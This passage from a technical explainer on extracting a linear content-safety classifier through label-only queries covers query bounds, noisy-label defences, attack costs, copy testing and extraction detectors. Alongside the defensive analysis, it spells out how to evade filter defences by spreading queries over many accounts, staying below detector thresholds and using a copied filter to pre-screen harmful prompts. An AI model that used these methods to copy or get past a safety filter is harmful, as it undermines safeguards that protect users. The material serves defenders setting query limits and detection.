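| Indoor-67 | 67 | 87.39% | 59.03% | 60.52% | about 37,000 |
| Caltech-256 | 256 | 94.13% | 62.83% | 62.94% | about 109,000 |

The budget was below the bound in every case, and agreement was much lower for the two datasets with many classes. Agreement on CIFAR-10 is high mainly because both classifiers are usually right. Their accuracies imply that both are correct, and therefore agree, on at least 92.1% of the test images. Someone who trained a classifier on CIFAR-10's public labels could presumably reach similar agreement without any queries.

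Sharing an encoder seems to help the attacker. Agreement was 3 to 14 points lower when the original used a smaller encoder, ViT-B/16, and the copy still used ViT-L/16. The smaller encoder also made the original less accurate, so the mismatch may not explain the whole difference.

There appears to be no published label-only test of this kind for text encoders. The attack by Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues on a frozen BERT encoder relied on returned scores. It is therefore unknown how many labels an attacker would need to copy a linear text classifier by querying it with real sentences.

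## When the returned labels are noisy or randomised

A single wrong answer can ruin dimension coupling or line search, because both rely on bisection. The ellipsoid method is no more robust. Chen and colleagues left it out of their noisy experiments because even a small amount of noise makes it exclude the true classifier from the version space.

The number of extra queries that noise requires depends on which inputs get wrong labels and whether the errors repeat.

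| Source of wrong labels | Example | Answer to an identical second query |
|---|---|---|
| Independent flips | The service reverses each answer with probability ρ | A fresh answer, wrong with probability ρ |
| Fixed flips | A secret key and the input determine which answers the service reverses | The same answer |
| Flips near the boundary | The service draws slightly different weights for each query | A fresh answer, close to a coin flip if the input is near the boundary |
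| Imperfect linear fit | The service also blocks any prompt with a banned word | The same answer |

### Majority voting

The simplest remedy for independent flips is to send every query r times and take the most frequent answer. On average, r(1 − ρ) of the answers are correct. The vote fails only if r/2 or fewer are correct, which is a shortfall of at least r(½ − ρ) from the average. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that a count strays far from its average, gives a failure probability of at most exp(−r(1 − 2ρ)²/2).

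A learner that needs q correct labels can let each vote fail with probability δ/q, so that all of them succeed with probability at least 1 − δ. Solving for r gives 2 ln(q/δ)/(1 − 2ρ)². Chandrasekaran and colleagues use a looser inequality and prove that

8/(1 − 2ρ)² × q ln(q/δ)

queries are enough to succeed with probability 1 − 2δ, where the second δ covers the learner's own chance of failure. The result holds for any learner that uses chosen-point queries. It also holds if the flip rate varies between inputs, as long as ρ is the highest rate and is below one half.

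The table shows how many queries voting adds to the 900 that the ellipsoid method took on Digits (d = 64, vector error 0.0001), with δ = 0.05.

| How the learner sets the number of repeats | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Formula of Chandrasekaran and colleagues | 110,000 | 1,760,000 |
| Hoeffding's inequality | 27,600 | 441,000 |
| Exact binomial probabilities | 13,500 | 330,000 |
| Stopping each vote once one label leads by enough | 5,600 | 112,000 |

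In the last row, the learner stops a vote when one label is ahead by 5 answers for ρ = 0.1, or by 25 for ρ = 0.4. Most votes then end early, so the average number of repeats falls to about 6 and 125, respectively.

### Updating probabilities instead of voting

Even the best of these votes wastes queries, because the learner waits until it is almost certain of each label before using it. The noisy version of dimension coupling uses each answer immediately and corrects mistakes later. In each plane, it keeps a probability for every possible direction of w's projection. It sends the query that splits the total probability in half, then multiplies the probability of each direction by 2(1 − ρ) if it fits the answer and by 2ρ if it doesn't.

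Suppose ρ = 0.1 in the earlier example of a projection at 26.6 degrees, and the service flips its third answer. "Blocked" means the angle is larger than the one tested.

| Query | Angle tested | Answer | Probability that the direction is between 0° and 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | blocked | 22.5% |
| 2 | 90° | allowed | 40.5% |
| 3 | 45° | blocked (wrong) | 8.1% |
| 4 | 70° | allowed | 14.6% |
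| 5 | 56° | allowed | 26.2% |
| 6 | 48° | allowed | 47.2% |

After the wrong answer, plain bisection would search between 45 and 90 degrees forever. Here the true range keeps 8% of the probability, and three correct answers raise it enough that the seventh query tests 37 degrees, back below 45.

Chen and colleagues prove that the Bayesian method takes on the order of log(1/ε) + log(1/δ) queries per plane, where ε is the permitted error in the plane. The query count for voting instead multiplies log(1/ε) by log(1/δ), among other factors. In their experiments with d = 1,000 and the same number of queries for both methods, the Bayesian method's errors were ten times smaller than voting's when ρ was 0.01, and a thousand times smaller when ρ was 0.2.

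On Digits, Chandrasekaran and colleagues' implementation needed 36,546 queries to reach an error of 0.0001 at ρ = 0.4, or about 580 in each of 63 planes. The voting formula gives 1.76 million queries, about 48 times as many. At Amazon's price, the 36,546 queries cost $3.65.

Little room for improvement remains. In information theory, an answer that is wrong with probability ρ carries at most 1 − H(ρ) bits, where

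H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ).

At ρ = 0.4, each label carries at most 0.029 bits of information. Dividing the noise-free counting bound for Digits, 839, by 0.029 gives a minimum of about 28,900 queries, and the experiment used only 27% more. The same division gives approximate minimums for the content filter at an angular error of 0.01.

| Flip rate ρ | Bits per answer | Minimum queries for the filter |
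|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5,097 |
| 0.01 | 0.919 | 5,500 |
| 0.1 | 0.531 | 9,600 |
| 0.2 | 0.278 | 18,300 |
| 0.4 | 0.029 | 175,500 |

Flipping labels independently is therefore a poor defence. Flipping one label in ten less than doubles the minimum number of queries an attacker needs, and it gives honest users the wrong label a tenth of the time. To raise the minimum tenfold, the service would have to flip nearly a third of its labels.

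The Bayesian method requires the flip rate ρ, which an attacker can easily measure by sending one vector 1,000 times and counting the less common answer. If ρ is 10%, this estimate is accurate to within about one percentage point.

### Flips that repeat

A service can prevent attackers from removing noise by repeating a query and taking the majority label if it makes the label flips depend on the input. It might compute a keyed hash of the input, a number that looks random to anyone without the secret key, and reverse the label for a tenth of the possible hash values. Repeating a query whose label is reversed then returns the same wrong label every time.

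An attacker who can choose vectors gets around this by changing a vector's last few digits. This changes the hash but leaves the true label the same unless the vector is extremely close to the boundary, so a vote over slightly different vectors works as before. Noisy dimension coupling hardly needs this trick, because its dividing line moves after every answer and it rarely sends the same vector twice.

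The owner could round each vector before computing the hash, so that nearby vectors get the same flip decision. The attacker would then need larger changes to get a new flip decision, which limits how precisely a vote can locate the boundary. An attacker who sends text has less control, since adding a comma may move the embedding further than the attacker wants. But fixed flips hurt honest users more than independent ones do, because resubmitting a harmless prompt that the service wrongly blocked never gets it through.

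### Flip rates that vary between inputs

The flip rate may also vary from point to point. If it never exceeds some η below one half, voting still works even when the attacker doesn't know where the rate is high, because each label is more likely to be right than wrong. A simpler method that averages labels can fail in this case.

That method sends random vectors, adds up those that the service blocks, subtracts those that it allows, and takes the direction of the total. With a uniform flip rate, errors shorten the total without changing its direction. But suppose d = 2, the true weight vector is (1, 0), and the service flips 10% of answers only where the two coordinates have the same sign. These flips shrink the total along only one diagonal, so its direction settles 6.3 degrees from the true one, however many queries the attacker sends. At a flip rate of 40%, the error is 33.7 degrees.

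A learner that corrects its copy one mistake at a time avoids this problem. Yan and Zhang, in *Revisiting Perceptron* (2017), analysed one that needs no chosen vectors, only random inputs spread evenly over a sphere. It assumes a homogeneous classifier and queries inputs whose distance from the copy's boundary is between b/2 and b. When the service's label contradicts the copy w′ at an input z of length 1, the learner replaces w′ with

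w′ − 2(w′·z)z,

which is its mirror image in the plane perpendicular to z. The reflection reverses the copy's label at z and leaves its length unchanged. Some reflections respond to flipped labels and make the copy worse, but on average the angle shrinks. After each halving of the angle, the learner also narrows the band.

Reaching a disagreement of ε takes a total on the order of d ln(1/ε)/(1 − 2η)² labels, up to smaller logarithmic factors. Yan and Zhang prove a lower bound of nearly the same size, so the factor 1/(1 − 2η)² is unavoidable when the flip probability is η at every point. This factor is 1.6 for η = 0.1 and 25 for η = 0.4.

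### A fresh classifier for every query

All these guarantees weaken as the flip rate approaches one half. In 2014, Alabdulmohsin, Gao and Zhang proposed a defence that pushes the flip rate towards one half where efficient learners send their queries. As Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe it, the service replaces the single weight vector with a learned Gaussian distribution, chosen so that almost any draw classifies accurately. For each query, it draws a new weight vector w and returns the sign of w·z.

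If the mean weight vector μ and the query z both have length 1, and the weights vary with standard deviation σ in every direction, the score is Gaussian with mean μ·z and standard deviation σ. The service's answer therefore differs from the mean classifier's with probability Φ(−|μ·z|/σ). It differs about once in 740 queries at a distance of 3σ from the mean boundary, 16% of the time at a distance of σ, and half the time on the boundary.

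Dimension coupling and the ellipsoid method both choose queries near the boundary. Chandrasekaran and colleagues measured an average flip rate close to one half on the queries that dimension coupling generated, and neither method recovered the model. Majority voting also needs more repeats near the boundary. At a small distance x from it, the flip rate ρ satisfies 1 − 2ρ ≈ 0.8x/σ, so the number of repeats grows as (σ/x)². Halving x therefore requires four times as many repeats, whereas noise-free bisection requires one more query.

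The averaging method works against this defence when the weights vary equally in all directions. Most queries in random directions land far enough from the boundary to get informative answers, and the flips are symmetric around μ, so errors perpendicular to μ cancel. An attacker can also estimate how noisy the service is from the length of the average. Chandrasekaran and colleagues' algorithm assumes an upper limit on σ and reports failure if the average is shorter than that limit allows.

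With averaging, the number of queries grows as 1/ε², where ε is the vector error. In experiments, averaging took at most about 10,000 queries for an error of 0.1 and about 10 million for 0.001. The proof requires far more, so the experiments used its constant divided by factors such as 100 or 1,000 to get usable numbers. For 768 dimensions and a small σ, a direct calculation gives about 120,000 queries for an angular error of 0.1 and 12 million for 0.01. Those 12 million queries are about 1,700 times as many as dimension coupling needs without noise, and would cost $1,200 at Amazon's price. The attacker can send all the queries in parallel.

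### What randomisation costs honest users

The defence reportedly caused no notable loss of accuracy, and on 15 datasets the attackers' errors in the weights were typically ten times larger than when the service used one fixed model. But prompts near the boundary get inconsistent answers, so a user can resubmit a blocked prompt until it gets through. A prompt with a 60% chance of being blocked each time has a 92% chance of getting through within five attempts, whether it is harmful or harmless.

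If the weights vary equally in every direction, noise that rarely changes users' results also gives little protection. Suppose the service lets each drawn classifier disagree with the mean classifier on 1% of evenly spread inputs. In 768 dimensions, this limits σ to 0.0011. An attacker can first make a rough copy, accurate to a few hundredths of a radian, using queries far enough from the boundary to get reliable answers. The attacker then sends 16 queries in each of the 767 directions perpendicular to the copy, estimates the copy's error in each direction from the share of "blocked" answers, and corrects it. This reduces the total error to about 0.01 radians. The second stage takes 12,272 queries, a thousandth of what averaging needs, because nearly random answers are still informative when σ is small and known.

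The service can do better by varying the weights most in directions where real embeddings hardly vary. In the earlier example with variances of 1 and 0.01, suppose the first weight is fixed at 1 and the second is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. A newly drawn classifier disagrees with the mean classifier on only 1.3% of ordinary inputs, but 27% of the time it allows the chosen vector (0.3, 1), which the mean classifier blocks.

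However, as the earlier example showed, an attacker can get such weights wrong and still predict the labels of nearly all ordinary inputs. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019), a review of defences, criticises the 2014 work for showing that the recovered weights were far from the mean, but not that the attacker failed to get a good classifier. The review adds that attackers who used their copies to evade the service still often succeeded, though their success rate fell from 80% to 65% on some datasets.

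A service could instead switch at random between a few complete classifiers. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, show that an attacker with enough labels can then copy the service's behaviour to within twice the error rate of its worst classifier. With two classifiers that disagree on a share Δ of inputs, the attacker does best by copying the one the service uses more often. If the service picks the other classifier with probability p, the copy disagrees with the service's answers on a share Δp of inputs.

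The attacker's copy will disagree with the service often only if the service mixes classifiers that differ a lot, which requires at least one of them to be inaccurate. Suppose two classifiers have error rates of 4% and 6% and disagree on 8% of inputs. Using each half the time raises the service's error from 4% to 5% and leaves the attacker's copy disagreeing with the service on 4% of inputs. Both quantities change in proportion to p, so the best policy is either to mix equally or to use only the better classifier. Vorobeychik and Li tested mixing on spam filters that used separate halves of the features. Mixing hindered copying when the filters had little training data, but with more data the filters became similar and the advantage faded.

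### Perturbing scores but not labels

A service that returns probabilities as well as labels can distort the probabilities without changing the label. *ADS-C* (Ullah and Khojasteh, 2026) does this for image classifiers. For each input, it calculates the strongest distortion that provably keeps the top label the same, so users who read only the label see no change. Copies trained on the distorted probabilities were 17.1 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-100 than copies trained on the labels alone, and 29.7 points less accurate on CIFAR-10.

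The defence would presumably also spoil the equation-solving attack. But an attacker can ignore the probabilities, and Ullah and Khojasteh confirm that a label-only attack works exactly as well as before. The label-only query count is therefore also the relevant one for a service that protects its scores this way. Ullah and Khojasteh also describe variants that occasionally let the label change, which makes the protection less predictable with a controlled loss of accuracy.

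### An original that is not quite linear

If the service adds a banned-word rule to its classifier, no linear copy can match all its answers, so opt, the smallest disagreement that any linear classifier achieves, is above zero. The attacker can hope for a copy that disagrees on opt + ε of inputs, and for some input distributions even the best active learner needs on the order of

d × (opt/ε)²

queries, according to results that Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite. A known algorithm comes within logarithmic factors of this, times a factor that measures how widely the near-best classifiers disagree with one another.

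The ratio is squared because the attacker must choose between candidates that are almost equally good. Suppose opt is 1% and two candidates disagree with the service on 1% and 1.1% of inputs. They can disagree with each other on up to 2% of inputs. Only those inputs help tell them apart, and on them the better candidate matches the service 52.5% of the time. Detecting this advantage with 95% confidence takes about 1,100 queries. If the gap between the candidates' disagreement rates with the service were a tenth as large, it would take a hundred times as many.

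For d = 768 and opt = 1%, the rates give these counts, ignoring constants and logarithms. The last column is for a learner that gets labels for random inputs rather than choosing which inputs to query.

| Extra disagreement ε | Total disagreement | Selected queries | Random queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 768 | 154,000 |
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 76,800 | 8.4 million |
| 0.01% | 1.01% | 7.7 million | 776 million |

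The 768 in the first row is below the counting bound of 3,831 queries for 1% disagreement, so the main constraint there is the number of queries ordinarily needed to learn a hyperplane. Going from the first row to the second takes many more queries and removes less than half of the disagreement. Going to the third removes almost none of the rest, so an attacker has little reason to make ε much smaller than opt.

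An attacker who accepts a cruder copy avoids the squared term. Yan and Zhang's algorithm needs only about d ln(1/ε) labels if opt is below ε by a factor of roughly ln d (6.6 for the filter) times an unspecified constant. The chosen-point algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues works at any noise level, but with its weaker O(opt) + ε guarantee. For a banned-word rule, testing suspicious words separately and adding the rule to the copy works better than either algorithm.

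## Setting a query limit and testing a copy

Suppose the content filter's owner is choosing a query limit. The encoder has d = 768 outputs, the filter blocks one prompt in a thousand (p = 0.001), and the owner will tolerate a copy whose labels differ from the filter's on 1% of inputs.

A copy that allows every prompt would meet the 1% target, since 1% is more than p. The target makes more sense as a limit on the error in the weight vector. An error of 1% corresponds to θ = 0.0314 radians, or 1.8 degrees, under the earlier formula θ/π, which ignores the intercept and assumes equal variance in every direction.

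The real boundary lies 3.09 standard deviations from the mean. By the earlier formula for off-centre boundaries, a copy with this angular error and the right offset disagrees with the filter on about 0.0084% of prompts. Out of 100,000 prompts, the filter blocks 100. The copy misses about four of those and wrongly blocks about four others.

### The counts for this filter

The table gives the numbers of queries for θ = 0.0314 and shows which of them rest on proofs, measurements or assumptions.

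| Quantity | Queries | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum for any method | 3,831 | Proved for exact labels and no prior knowledge |
| Finding a blocked prompt at random | 1,000 on average | Proved, given a value of p measured from logs |
| Finding one in a public collection | about 5 | Assumes the filter blocks 70% of the collection |
| Cutting an ellipsoid, chosen vectors | about 5,300 | Measured for d ≤ 75, assumed to hold at 768 |
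| Dimension coupling, chosen vectors | 6,157 | Proved for exact labels |
| Path bisection, images | about 10,100 | Assumes Gaussian embeddings |
| Word replacement, text | about 33,000 | Assumes Gaussian embeddings and typical gaps between neighbouring texts |
| Minimum with 10% of labels flipped | about 7,200 | Proved for independent flips |

An attacker with no examples of blocked prompts needs about 4,800 queries, including the random search. The search hardly reduces the 3,831 queries still needed after it, because its answers are almost always "allowed" and carry about 0.01 bits each. The owner of an ordinary safety filter should leave the search out, as explained earlier, and use 3,831.

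The image figure would apply if the service filtered images instead of text. It accounts for the crossings bunching together when all the paths start from one blocked image. Ten bisections on each of 845 paths would just miss the target, and eleven reach it with 9,295 queries. Labelling the other end of each path takes another 845 queries.

For text, the estimate is five queries on each of about 6,600 paths, or about 33,000, plus those needed to label the starting prompts. It also assumes that the blocked prompts at the start of the paths are varied. Only the 3,831 figure holds for every method. The text estimate is for one simple method, and a better way of choosing texts could need far fewer queries, so a limit near 33,000 could be too high even for a service that accepts only text.

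### What a limit guarantees

If the owner allows 3,000 queries, no attacker can guarantee an angular error of 0.0314 or less for every possible weight vector. An attacker who knows nothing about the weights has at most a one in 2^830 chance of coming that close to a randomly chosen vector. But the attacker may still be able to make a slightly less accurate copy. The next table gives the smallest angular error the counting bound permits at each query limit, and the share of blocked prompts that a copy with that error would miss.

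| Query limit | Smallest angular error | Blocked prompts missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.42 (24°) | about 52% |
| 2,000 | 0.17 (9.5°) | about 22% |
| 3,000 | 0.067 (3.8°) | about 9% |
| 3,831 | 0.031 (1.8°) | about 4% |

No known method does quite this well, so a real attacker's copy would probably be worse. But even a copy that misses 22% of blocked prompts could help an attacker sort hundreds of drafts offline and send only the most promising ones.

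The table also assumes that the attacker starts without a trained classifier. Starting with one lowers the minimum, to 2,530 queries in the earlier example. The owner can estimate this head start by training a classifier on public examples and comparing it with the filter. If the public classifier already meets the target, no query limit can prevent a copy of that quality.

If the limit is between 3,831 and about 6,000 queries, the bound doesn't rule out a copy, but no method in the table is proven to produce one. Above 6,157, an attacker who can send chosen vectors has a method that provably works.

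### What the queries cost

Microsoft sells a comparable service, Azure AI Content Safety, which charges for text in records of up to 1,000 characters. Its classifier may work quite differently, but its prices give a sense of the cost. In reply to a question posted in August 2025, *Why are Content Safety input tokens so expensive?* (Dziaugys, 2025), a volunteer moderator on Microsoft's support forum quoted $0.38 per 1,000 records. That is about half the launch price of $0.75 that *Introducing Azure AI Content Safety* (Zarfati, 2023) announced.

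At $0.38 per 1,000 queries, the minimum of 3,831 queries costs $1.46, dimension coupling costs $2.34 and the text method costs about $12.50. The averaging attack on a service that randomises its weights takes about 1.2 million queries at this precision, which would still cost only about $460. The image method would cost about $15 at the 2023 launch price of $1.50 per 1,000 images.

Price therefore doesn't protect the filter, and an ordinary usage quota may not either. Microsoft's free tier includes 5,000 text records a month, more than the minimum number of queries. One free account could send enough queries for dimension coupling in two months and for the text method in seven.

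### Testing a copy

The simplest test of a copy is to compare its labels with the filter's on n inputs drawn at random from the traffic that matters and not used to build the copy. If the two disagree on a fraction r of that traffic, they agree on all n inputs with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when r is about 3/n, so n agreements show with 95% confidence that the disagreement rate is at most about 3/n. That limit is 1% for 300 inputs and 0.1% for 3,000. One disagreement in the sample raises the limit to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n.

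The test is valid for measuring overall disagreement but almost worthless for a filter with p = 0.001. A copy that allows everything has a 74% chance of agreeing with the filter on all 300 prompts, because the sample probably contains no blocked prompt.

The owner should therefore test the two kinds of mistake separately. To measure missed blocks, the owner can run the copy on 300 logged prompts that the filter blocked. If the copy blocks them all, it misses at most 1% of what the filter blocks.

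To check for wrongful blocks, 300 prompts that the copy blocks are a better sample than 300 that the filter allows. If the filter also blocks all 300 of the copy's blocked prompts, at most 1% of the copy's blocks are wrong. Testing on 300 allowed prompts is not enough, because a copy that wrongly blocks 1% of allowed prompts has a 5% chance of passing, even though it makes ten wrongful blocks for every prompt the filter blocks.

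An attacker can easily do the second test by running the copy offline on public prompts and sending the filter 300 that the copy blocks. The first is harder, because finding 300 prompts that the filter blocks takes about 300,000 queries of random traffic. Sending prompts that the copy only just allows takes fewer queries. For Gaussian embeddings, 0.16% of prompts score within 0.3 standard deviations below the copy's boundary. If the filter allows 490 of these in a row, the copy's misses in that band amount to at most about 1% of the filter's blocks. A copy with an angular error of 0.0314 would fail this test, since the filter would block about 13 of the 490. The test can't find misses far from the boundary, such as those caused by a separate list of banned words.

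The 95% applies to one test of one copy. If an attacker tests twenty bad copies on separate samples and keeps any that pass, there is a good chance that at least one will. None of these tests measures the weight vector.

### How an estimate goes wrong

Published query counts often leave out constants. For this filter, the formula d log(1/ε) with ε = 0.01 gives 3,537 queries with natural logarithms and 5,103 with base 2. The first figure is below the proved minimum of 3,831, so the formula can't be used as an actual count. When a formula gives a number below the minimum, or when changing the base of the logarithm changes the decision, the owner should use it only to see how the count grows.

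When real embeddings vary more in some directions than others, the filter can take far fewer queries to copy than the minimum calculated with d = 768. If only 50 directions affected the labels of real prompts, the minimum for θ = 0.0314 would fall to 246 queries. The owner can check this before any attack by finding the directions in which real embeddings vary most, refitting the filter with only the first r of them, and running both label tests on the result. If the smaller classifier passes, r gives a better estimate than d of the queries needed for a copy that only has to work on real prompts.

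Retraining changes the weight vector, so answers from before and after come from different classifiers. An attacker caught mid-attack would see contradictions, such as a different answer to a repeated query near the boundary. An owner who tests an old copy against the new filter would also overestimate how much the copy disagrees with the filter it was made from.

The protection from retraining depends on how far the weights move. If retraining turns the weight vector by 0.1 radians, an attacker who had copied the old filter exactly needs at least 1,280 new queries to get back within 0.0314 radians. If retraining turns the vector by less than 0.0314 radians, the old copy still meets the target. Retraining every month on slightly more data might therefore add little protection, which the owner can check by measuring the angle between successive weight vectors.

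### Several accounts

With a limit of 3,000 queries per account, someone with three accounts can make 9,000. The 6,157 queries for dimension coupling come to about 123 per account when spread evenly over 50 accounts. No single account looks unusual, so the owner has to apply the limit to related accounts together or look for the attack in the combined traffic.

In *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026) study this problem for generative models, which attackers copy by collecting their responses. They argue that an attacker with hundreds of accounts can easily get around detectors that examine one account at a time. Their countermeasure makes the random choices behind a response depend on the meaning of the query and on how many similar queries the account has sent. Each account gets normal responses, but similar queries from different accounts get related ones,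 so extra accounts add less new information. In the simplest version, an attacker who sends T queries from each of K accounts learns no more than one who sends T queries from a single account.

The content filter has no random choices to link in this way. It gives every account the same label for the same vector, so an attacker gains from extra accounts by using them to send different vectors. The method might help a service that randomises its answers, by preventing an attacker from repeating a query across several accounts to average away the noise.

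### Detecting extraction in the traffic

An owner can also look for attacks in the stream of queries. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, compare windows of 1,500 queries with batches of past honest traffic. They embed each query and calculate the maximum mean discrepancy between the two batches. To do this, they add the average similarity within one batch to the average similarity within the other, then subtract twice the average similarity between the batches. The result is close to zero when both batches come from the same distribution. The detector raises an alarm when the discrepancy is larger than 95% of those between pairs of honest batches.

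They tested it on 14 pairings of attack queries and ordinary queries.

| Attacker's share of the window | Windows flagged |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% |
| 10% | 93.7% |
| 25% or more | 100% |

For a service with a million prompts a day, a false-alarm rate of 0.3% means about two false alarms a day. An attacker who kept to 5% of the traffic would need 440 windows to send 33,000 queries and would almost certainly trigger an alarm. At 1%, a share that Liu and colleagues did not test, the attack would take just over three days. The detector is much less sensitive with smaller windows. In tests on five of the pairings, it flagged 74.4% of 1,500-query windows at a 5% share, but 1.2% of 100-query windows.

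Liu and colleagues also found that an attacker could lower detection at a 5% share from 84% to 70% by choosing queries that resemble honest traffic, but the copy's agreement with the original fell from 78.3% to 70.1% in that test. A slow attack can also contaminate the reference traffic, which the owner treats as honest. When attack queries made up 1% of the reference traffic, detection at a 5% share fell from 59.7% to 31.0%. When they made up 5%, the detector flagged 62.7% of honest windows.

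The queries in these attacks were text generated from Wikipedia articles, reading-comprehension questions in a fixed template, and medical questions. None of the attacks searched for a decision boundary, so the detection rates can't be carried over to line search or dimension coupling.

Two other studies from 2026 did test boundary-seeking queries, but on images. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) describes a way to detect attackers who alter an image slightly until a classifier mislabels it. The detector groups similar images, then tests whether the classifier's confidence within a group depends on earlier queries, as it does when an attacker uses each answer to choose the next image. Similar images that aren't part of an attack, such as frames from a security camera, usually pass this test.

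Lee and colleagues hid the first 50 queries of each attack among 7,000 ordinary images. For three label-only attacks, the detector caught 98% to 100% of the attack queries, with false-positive rates between 0% and 9%. It needed an average of 20 queries with one dataset and 45 with the other.

However, these attackers kept working near one image because they wanted to fool the classifier, not copy it. Copying by path bisection from a single blocked image would probably look similar, since all the crossings lie close to that image. But the detector examines only groups of at least 15 similar queries, so an attacker who used a new pair of images for each eleven-query path might stay below that threshold.

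*DiMEx* (Thesia and Suthar, 2026) tested a detector against an actual copying attack, which generates images that the original classifier is uncertain about. The detector checks for a steady drift in the features of successive queries and for disagreement among several classifiers. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the attack's success rate from 84.9% to 21.6%. This is weaker evidence because the paper reports a 1.4-point loss of accuracy for legitimate users instead of a false-alarm rate. A bisection also reverses direction about half the time, so it may not produce a steady drift.

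The content filter's owner can also monitor scores, since the service computes one for every query even though it returns only the label. *CITED* (2026) assumes that attackers query near the boundary while most honest users stay away from it. A rare label should make this difference easier to see. If the embeddings are Gaussian, a window of 1,500 honest prompts contains on average one prompt within 0.1 standard deviations of this filter's boundary. An attacker who sends 5% of the queries in a window sends 75, and if half of those are late bisection steps, they add more than 30 prompts that close to the boundary. With real embeddings, many more honest prompts may fall near the boundary, so the owner should measure the normal number from logs before setting an alarm. There appears to be no published test of this kind of detector on label-only attacks against a linear text classifier.
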